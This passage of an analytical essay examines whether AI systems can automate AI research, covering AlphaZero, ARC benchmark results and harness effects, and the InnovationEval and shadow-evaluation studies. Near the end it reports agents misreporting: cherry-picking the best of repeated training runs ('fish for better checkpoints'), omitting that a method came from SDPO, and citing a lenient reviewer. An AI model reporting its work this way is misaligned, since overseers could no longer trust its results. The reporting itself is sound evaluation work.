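The fourth step resembles next-token prediction. If p is the probability that the network gives a move and π is the share of its effort that the search devoted to that move, training lowers the sum of −π log p over all the possible moves. For example, the network might give a move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it leads to strong positions and devotes 60% of its effort to it. Training then raises the network's probability towards 60%. Next time, the network favours the move before the search begins, so the search can concentrate on what happens afterwards.

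The network's first suggestion corresponds to crystallised intelligence, and the improvement from searching corresponds to fluid intelligence. Training turns the results of each search into knowledge, which makes the next search more productive. AlphaZero, a later program, started with the rules and no human games, but it could easily generate games to practise on. Eli notes that it learns less from each game than a person does but plays so many that it becomes superhuman at Go within hours.

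In a research version of this process, AI systems would run experiments and interpret the results, and the company would train the next model on the findings that held up. The gains could be large even if the models' fluid intelligence never improved. Any engineer would find a model enormously useful if it reasoned about as well as today's but had read everything that civilisation would know after another few hundred years of progress.

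Go is unusually well suited to this process, however. The program can try any legal move on a simulated board almost instantly, and at the end of the game the rules determine exactly who won. In AI research, testing an idea may require a training run that takes weeks, and the result may depend on the model's scale or on a bug. A higher benchmark score may not mean a better model. There are also far more possible research ideas than legal moves in Go, and there is less to indicate which are worth exploring.

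The comparison works best for parts of research where results can be measured easily and reliably, such as making code run faster. Agents have already found real improvements there through automated search. How much more of the work agents could do if companies built new training tasks is a separate question.

Another limitation is that AlphaZero improved the networks that guided its search but not the search procedure, which people wrote. Automated AI research could go further, since its subject includes the methods models use to learn and reason. It might need to produce many ordinary findings before reaching one that improves those methods, and sceptics doubt that it would ever reach one.

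### Whether the argument is circular

Tsvi's circularity objection is strongest if inventing a system with fluid intelligence itself takes a lot of fluid intelligence. Automated researchers that relied mostly on stored knowledge would then contribute little to inventing one, however many there were.

Greenblatt understands why his argument looks circular but makes two claims in reply. First, he argues that a great deal of AI research roughly like today's would probably lead to human-level fluid intelligence. He bases this on his observations of machine learning, current trends, and some specific ideas that he chose not to describe. Second, he argues that AI systems could do this research without very high fluid intelligence themselves, though he expects them to adapt over a few months as well as somewhat weaker human engineers and scientists, at least on the relevant tasks.

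If both claims are true, the argument isn't circular. People can build a system with an ability they lack. The AlphaGo team, for example, built a program that played Go far better than they could. Tsvi could answer that designing AlphaGo required fluid intelligence, which the team had plenty of. The disagreement is then about whether inventing fluid intelligence also depends heavily on having it. Eli doubts that it does, though without much confidence, because most progress in deep learning has come from tinkering, running experiments and improving a measured result.

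Greenblatt's reply shows that his position is coherent, but not that it is probable. Nobody else can assess the ideas he keeps private, and past progress from tinkering is only indirect evidence about a discovery not yet made. His second claim also requires more than memorised knowledge, because adapting over several months is close to the long-run learning that he considers models' weaker side. His forecast therefore depends on fluid intelligence improving considerably before full automation, even if it stays below the human level. One reply to *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests that training on varied tasks could supply part of this improvement by giving models stored rules of thumb for exploring an unfamiliar problem and updating on what they find. How far such rules would carry over to new kinds of research is uncertain.

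Eli relies less on any single route. He gives an 80% chance that AI could become strategically superhuman without strong fluid intelligence, by combining many specialised skills. He gives a 40% chance that models will develop fluid intelligence through more of the same work and fairly simple ideas, and a 30% chance that one or two breakthroughs are missing, in which case large numbers of AI engineers would help people find them. The last two possibilities exclude each other, but either could be true alongside the first, so the figures can add up to more than 100%. He calls them rough guesses, but they suggest that he would still be confident if one route failed.

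He also describes what might happen if models did nearly all routine work but people still supplied the crucial insights. The companies would know what was missing, would have enormous incentives to find it, and could put many of the world's best minds on the problem with superhuman engineering support. Tsvi responds that people overestimate how useful models are, that researchers can't simply move their attention wherever it is needed, and that politics might intervene. But he concedes he hadn't considered a hundred thousand technically trained people trying hard to build AGI, and that this would substantially shorten his timelines if it were likely.

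The circularity objection applies mainly to what comes after automation, when today's kind of research has to produce something that thinks in a new way. It is a much weaker objection to the forecast that AI systems will take over today's kind of research. That forecast carries half the weight in Greenblatt's own estimate, and it depends on whether models can do research they have not seen before, which people can test directly.

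## What the ARC benchmarks show about solving unfamiliar tasks

The ARC benchmarks test whether a system can solve problems it has not seen before. They contain no AI research, and they require so little knowledge that knowing many facts should hardly help. Language models did badly on them for years, which sceptics took as evidence that models mostly reuse what they have learned. Scores then rose very fast in 2025 and 2026, so sceptics now need either a good explanation for the scores or a different argument.

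### What each version asks of a solver

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, one before and one after a change, and has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle objects might fall as if under gravity, and in another everything except the largest shape might disappear.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles shouldn't help. Each also comes with only a few examples, too few for a network to learn the rule through ordinary training. The rules rely only on "core knowledge", the basic expectations about objects and shapes that people are born with or develop very early. Official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps hidden from developers.

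ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning, such as applying several rules in order. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version, people spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner.

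The designers tried to keep out anything a model might recognise. The games contain no letters, digits or everyday symbols, and avoid conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. They also ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that random play could not beat any level after the first, which is deliberately easy.

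ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which carry a small risk of leaking because the testers have to send them to the model's provider. It reserves another 55 fully private games for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the hidden puzzles were much more like the public ones, so a developer could prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing them.

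### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3 scores each completed level by comparing the system with people playing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for the level is h actions and the system needed a, the level score is

(h ÷ a)².

For example, if a person needs 10 actions and the system takes 100, the system scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. Squaring the ratio further lowers the scores of systems that try every key until something works. ARC Prize sets h to roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level, and limits the extra credit for using fewer.

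Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. A system that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 ÷ 15 = 10% for the game. If it matched the human baseline on those levels, it would score 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Official runs also stop at about five times the human number of actions on a level, so in practice the system in the 100-action example would be stopped at about 50 actions and score nothing for that level.

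A system could score 30% on ARC-AGI-3 by finishing every game with a little under twice as many actions as a person, or by playing 30% of the games as well as a person and failing completely at the rest. Although people can reportedly solve 100% of the games, a typical person may score much lower. ARC Prize gave each game to ten members of the public and considered it for the benchmark if at least two finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Models scored far below that when the benchmark came out.

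Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them. The score measures how few experiments a player needs, but not how much computation or money it uses.

### How quickly the scores rose

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of operations that people had written by hand. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version, reports that the best score then stayed around 34% until early 2024, while developers scaled up basic language models more than 10,000-fold. This was good evidence for Chollet's view that more stored knowledge doesn't by itself help with new problems.

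Progress on ARC-AGI-1 came from systems that adapt while they work on a puzzle. Entrants in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, also improved sharply on earlier language models. This supports part of the sceptics' case, because storing more knowledge during training was not enough. But within a few years, developers found a way to give models some of the ability to adapt that they had lacked.

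The table tracks results on the two later versions. The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025), and the Opus 5 figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). For ARC-AGI-3, the cost per game is the total bill divided by the number of semi-private games (55).

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | – |
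| December 2025 | NVARC, the competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's refinement system | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% | about $180 |
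| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | about $475 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | about $340 |

Some of these results are not fully comparable. ARC Prize changed the human baseline after launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, and Opus 4.6 scored only 0.25% at the time. ARC Prize also reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next, according to its post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. But the large gains came after the prompt change. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%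 with the new wording, and Opus 5 scored 30% about two months later.

### What the harness adds

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% and found that much of the problem was memory. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some short notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest part too.

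OpenAI then ran the model on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises older material before the context window fills up. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in this result, but Chollet largely accepted it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he allows general settings open to every customer. ARC Prize now distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it write notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

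ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

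Heavy computation is a poor explanation for the near-perfect score, since the higher-scoring run cost less. Even within the Standard harness, Astra cost less at maximum reasoning effort than at medium effort, because it finished the games in fewer moves. It was still much more expensive than the human testers, at about $340 a game compared with roughly $13 to $21. ARC Prize paid the testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

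The harness clearly mattered a lot, but the adapter supplied only memory, not ideas about how to play. A person who could remember only their own notes would also do worse at these games. Research projects last for months, so a company automating research would use the best memory features it had. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter score is probably closer to how well Astra could perform for a company in practice.

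Scores are harder to interpret when people could see the games while developing the harness. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

NVIDIA's agent system AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) gives a model persistent memory, tools for running code and a supervisor that can intervene when progress stalls. In August, NVIDIA (2026) claimed that AVO had raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 100% is for the 25 public games, while the 30% is Opus 5's official score on the hidden games, which are harder.

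ARC Prize refuses to put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released software that gets 100% on those games by replaying what human players did. There is no sign that NVIDIA did anything similar, and AVO probably helped Opus 5 a great deal, because models had solved only six of the public games by the time Opus 5 came out. We don't know how much of this improvement would carry over to hidden games. ARC Prize described one entry in its 2026 competition whose developer found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the hidden score.

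### Whether developers trained models on similar puzzles

ARC Prize believes that leading models have trained on a lot of ARC-like material, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as arrays of numbers, and its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours that the numbers stand for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC uses. This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but not that it had seen the hidden ones, since the public puzzles use the same code.

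A company can train a model for the test without seeing the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could write new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, few hidden ones would be very different from everything in the training data, so the model could get a high score with little need to adapt during the test.

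Small specialised systems show how much preparation for a benchmark can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network trained only on ARC data, with 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single chip. The network solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2's.

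*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents a program with no neural network that searches for short rules with the help of hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Neither system could do anything resembling AI research, yet both scored much higher than o3's 3%, although the comparison is rough because o3 was tested on hidden puzzles. A score on the grid puzzles is weak evidence of general ability unless you also know how the system achieved it.

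ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, but Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Guanghan Ning compared Opus 5 with other models on Witness, his private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and only tied with two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

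Training on many similar games would produce this pattern. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower total score. Ning later confirmed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic has not explained the gain. Some targeted training seems likely, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Opus 5 also improved on games that few people outside Ning's project could have prepared it for.

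### Whether models got better at unfamiliar problems

Models' mistakes in the spring of 2026 looked much like what a sceptic would expect. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined these findings to copy the picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for Breakout, an old arcade game with a paddle and a ball, and wasted its moves as a result. Both models could identify what a key did, but they had trouble working out the rules of the whole game and sometimes substituted those of a familiar one.

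By September, Astra was describing each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing shorthand to keep track of the game. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra can't have memorised solutions to the hidden games unless they leaked, and it could not have been so efficient by trying moves blindly.

Chollet had also said in the spring, before this result, that any rapid improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Anyone who cited the low scores as evidence against the models should give the high ones some weight too. However, ARC Prize has not called Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop says there isn't enough evidence to do so.

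Better general problem-solving, targeted training and improved memory can all be part of the explanation. Developers may well have trained their models on many games, and the models may have learned a way of investigating games that also works on new ones. Better memory would then have let them keep what they found out. If so, the models do generalise, but from training games to a hidden game of the same broad kind.

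The Witness results suggest that the benefits of this preparation extend further than the shallow generalisation Spiesberger and colleagues found with reworded test questions, where gains did not spread to related benchmarks, but that they weaken as the games become less familiar. Chollet could fairly say that part of the model's skill comes from the preparation rather than from a general ability to solve new tasks. For automating research, the important question is whether companies could use similar preparation to give models equivalent skill at research problems, which are much harder to generate and check than games.

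### What the scores can say about research

People often used low ARC scores to argue that knowledge and the ability to solve new problems are separate. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March 2026, contrasted results above 90% on many parts of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with results below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. This was already out of date, because Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% the previous December. The survey was probably right that a system can be strong in one ability and weak in the other. But many people also took the low scores as a sign that models would stay poor at unfamiliar problems, and that prediction has not held up well.

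Models with low scores have also done substantial technical work. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto was struck that a model with 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 had, in OpenAI's words, "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI also credits the same model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Both are the company's own claims. Better memory settings would have raised the model's ARC score, but even with them it played the public games less well than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. A forecaster who expected no useful automation of AI research until models matched people on ARC-AGI-3 would have been too pessimistic.

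Higher ARC scores don't always come with better engineering either. TNW reports tests by Artificial Analysis in which Astra only matched Opus 5 on an index of coding agents, although it had scored about twice as high on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. A coding index leaves out a lot of research work, and Astra may well be better at those parts. Still, if difficulty with unfamiliar problems had been the main limit on coding agents, Astra should have scored higher than Opus 5 on the index.

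This is less surprising given that the benchmark leaves out slow, ambiguous feedback. A typical human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasts about seven minutes, the game responds at once, and it is clear whether the player has won. A training experiment can take weeks and still give an inconclusive result.

ARC is also designed to require no knowledge, which is sensible for measuring fluid intelligence. But this means it can't test whether models' vast knowledge makes up for weaker reasoning, as the case for early automation assumes.

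ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to one part of the sceptical case, which is that research requires learning a lot from a few expensive experiments. Working out an unfamiliar game in very few moves is a similar task on a small scale. Astra's result is therefore evidence against the claim that language models can only learn what they have practised a huge number of times. It is weak evidence about research itself, because a player chooses between a few keys and a click, while a researcher has to think of the possible experiments before choosing one.

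*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. It says this can include producing some new scientific results, but that paradigm-shifting innovation is well out of reach. All the models it tested scored below 1% on the benchmark at the time, but the paper does not treat passing it as a requirement for taking over technical work.

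AVO's other use, optimising GPU kernels for NVIDIA, is in a field that meets both conditions. These kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations. AVO explored more than 500 directions, kept 40 versions, and produced code up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, an existing kernel for computing attention. Speed is easy to measure, so the agent could tell when a change had worked. NVIDIA had already decided that faster attention was worth pursuing, so the agent did not have to make that judgement.

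ARC scores, whether low or high, don't show whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or interpret an ambiguous experiment. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, which would come closer to measuring these abilities if ARC Prize can find a fair way to score it. Until then, tests that give agents real research questions, such as InnovationEval, are a better guide.

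## How AI agents perform on research questions they could not have memorised

To test whether an agent can do research beyond its training data, testers need a question that people have answered well but whose answer the model has never seen. They can take one from a paper that appeared after the model's training data ends, or ask researchers for the question behind an unreleased paper. Such questions don't stay usable for long, because companies train new models on the published answers. Agents have mostly done badly on both kinds of question, though often for reasons that have little to do with how new the question was.

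### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can match a recent advance in machine learning without having read about it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results for one such advance, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026).

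SDPO changes how a model learns from its mistakes during RLVR. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR method, the model attempts each problem several times and a program scores the attempts. The training signal for an attempt is its score r minus the average score of the group:

A = r − mean(r)

Suppose a model writes eight programs for the same problem. Two pass their tests and score 1, and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes every token in the two good programs more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25. A failed program may be right except for one line, but training penalises all its lines equally. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

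The software that checks an attempt often returns more than a score, such as an error message with a line number. SDPO uses this extra information as follows:

1. The model attempts the problem as before.
2. The software runs the attempt and returns its feedback. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, that solution can serve as feedback too.
3. The same model reads the problem again together with the feedback, and computes how likely it would now be to write each token of its original attempt. It doesn't write a new answer.
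4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the revised ones, so that next time it is more likely to get the problem right without the feedback.

If a token had probability p before the feedback and q afterwards, its training signal is log(q ÷ p). For a faulty token that falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3. For a token that the feedback doesn't affect, it is log 1 = 0. Most of the training signal therefore falls on the mistake. In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, a small model wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that it should leave out n. This feedback changed the probabilities of only a few tokens.

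On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the software returned only a score, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. In biology, however, GRPO finished ahead for both models trained.

Distillation is an old technique that trains a model to match the probabilities of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. In SDPO, the teacher is the model itself with the feedback in its prompt. Reinforcement learning and the use of feedback in a prompt were also well known, so SDPO combines existing methods and is much less of a leap than the transformer. It is a good target because the dispute over automation is largely about whether models can find combinations like this.

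Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access and had not seen the SDPO paper. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next, until they succeeded or gave up.

The main result is the share of SDPO's gain that each agent achieved. To use invented scores, if the existing method scored 40 and SDPO scored 50, a technique that scored 43.5 would have achieved 35% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to, which makes its result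 closer to applying a known method than to finding a new combination. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

### Knowing the idea was not enough

These results alone would support the view that models lack ideas. But while Owen and Bye were finishing their work, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably did include the SDPO paper. Both models showed signs of having memorised its details, so the test could no longer measure whether they could come up with the idea themselves, only whether they could make it work.

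Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its description of its work never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but abandoned this after several experiments went badly. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change did little to improve its score. Owen and Bye also gave the older Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the published result.

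Giving the models the idea did not close the gap, so at least part of the problem lies in execution, which sceptics about far generalisation usually treat as the easier part of research. This undermines the assumption that models can already do all the routine work once a person has chosen the direction. It also means that the poor results of Sol and Fable 5 are weak evidence about originality, because they might have failed to execute even a brilliant idea.

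Fable 5.1's decision to give up is especially informative because a person who had read that a method works, and then got bad results with it, would probably first suspect a bug in their own version. An SDPO implementation can go wrong in several ways. Hübotter and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the teacher changed more slowly than the student and when they used a symmetric measure of the distance between the two. They also searched for the best settings. An agent that gets one of these details wrong could easily conclude that a good method doesn't work.

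InnovationEval has so far tested models against only one paper, SDPO, which is a demanding comparison because its idea worked. Nobody knows how many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours tried something else that year and failed. Most good researchers would probably also fail to find an improvement as large as SDPO's with one attempt and a fixed budget. People can also find published results hard to reproduce. The fairest comparison would give human engineers the same paper and the same computing power, and see how close they get.

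Owen and Bye nevertheless think progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models do far better on this task than models from a year ago would have. Astra's score is consistent with this, but it may reflect memory more than skill. To distinguish the two, Epoch will need a new paper for each generation of models.

### Questions from unpublished papers

InnovationEval measures success by a score that a program can calculate. Much research has no such score, and agents also have to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of research using "shadow evaluations". An agent worked on the main question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other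 submission.

They did this for two papers. The first was about whether developers can split a language model's persona (its stable habits of behaviour) into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Its accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly.

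The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing credits for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The team stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable version of each paper.

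The persona paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The reviewers objected to poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and writing that was very hard to follow. But they were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature, and both said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The persona agent also found that training a model narrowly to write in the style of a misbehaving one did not make it misbehave more broadly, which the reviewers thought might be interesting.

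The agents also did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and got reviews from outside services by browser and email. Before seeing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators what to expect. Nine of the 11 who answered the question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. The median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance for the papers.

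There are good reasons to suspect bias. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that ran the evaluation, was also an author of the original TabPFN paper. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. The core team includes people who think runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon.

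Bias is unlikely to have decided the outcome, though. The agents could ask a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished document, to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without reading them. The persona paper's main text contained no figures, while the human authors' paper had 15.

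The small sample is a bigger limitation, because two papers can't represent AI research. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions typical of a top conference, whereas much of the work inside AI companies is more incremental and may need less judgement. The researchers also say that nobody knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended questions of this kind.

The models are also no longer the newest. The team couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models still seem to fall short, at least on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

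### Judgement and persistence

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches to its alarm and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could outperform methods that ignore them, and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, objected that a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail.

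As an alternative, the agent proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. It beat two established methods on data the agent had artificially altered, scoring 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.60 on real data that had changed over time or differed between places.

The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. A later comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. By then the agent had built most of the paper around that claim, and it mostly responded by claiming less.

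The agents started with sensible ideas, so they seem to have understood the problem even though it was unfamiliar. But they then accepted or rejected those ideas on the basis of small, artificial experiments that couldn't settle the matter. Because they began with their most ambitious idea each time, this habit led them towards the least interesting one. Seeing that an experiment is too weak to justify dropping a good idea takes judgement, but it doesn't require inventing anything.

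The agents' AI reviewers pointed out that the persona agent had picked its traits by hand, and that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't mean that others would fail too. The human reviewers later made the same two objections. But the AI reviews listed these serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of running a better experiment. One outside reviewing service was much more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

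The reviewing model rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. These results therefore don't show that AI systems can already judge research and only need to act on their judgements. Kirgis and colleagues would need to run the same reviewers on some good papers to find out whether they can tell good papers from bad ones.

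The agents also stopped too early. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents could always check their remaining time and money, and the team had encouraged them to use what was left.

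Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on people's accounts of work. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but its plans don't reflect that speed. If the suspicion is right, agents stop work too early partly because very little text describes a week of research done at a model's speed.

To check whether the harness was the cause, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent had the opposite problem and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, so it had barely enough left to write the paper when it began to scale one up. Sol found a real dataset to test its alarm on, which was a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed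 nothing new.

Some failures were more mundane. The agents acknowledged rules about length and exploration time at the start but later broke them, probably because they lost track of the instructions when the harness summarised older material. Only one of the two used the review that the team had bought for each of them. The bug in OpenClaw also forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. Both papers failed in similar ways despite this difference, so the restarts probably weren't decisive. Still, better memory should fix some of these problems without making a model any more original.

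### Honest reporting

Sol and Fable 5 did not report their results reliably in InnovationEval. When they couldn't find an improvement, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the ones with the best scores. Reliable reports could make even a mediocre research agent useful, because a person could quickly pick out the few good results.

Training involves chance, so repeated runs of the same method give slightly different results. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's average. Picking the best run can therefore make a useless technique look like a modest advance. Judging by the transcripts, both models recognised this and still reran training to pick the best result. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained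 model).

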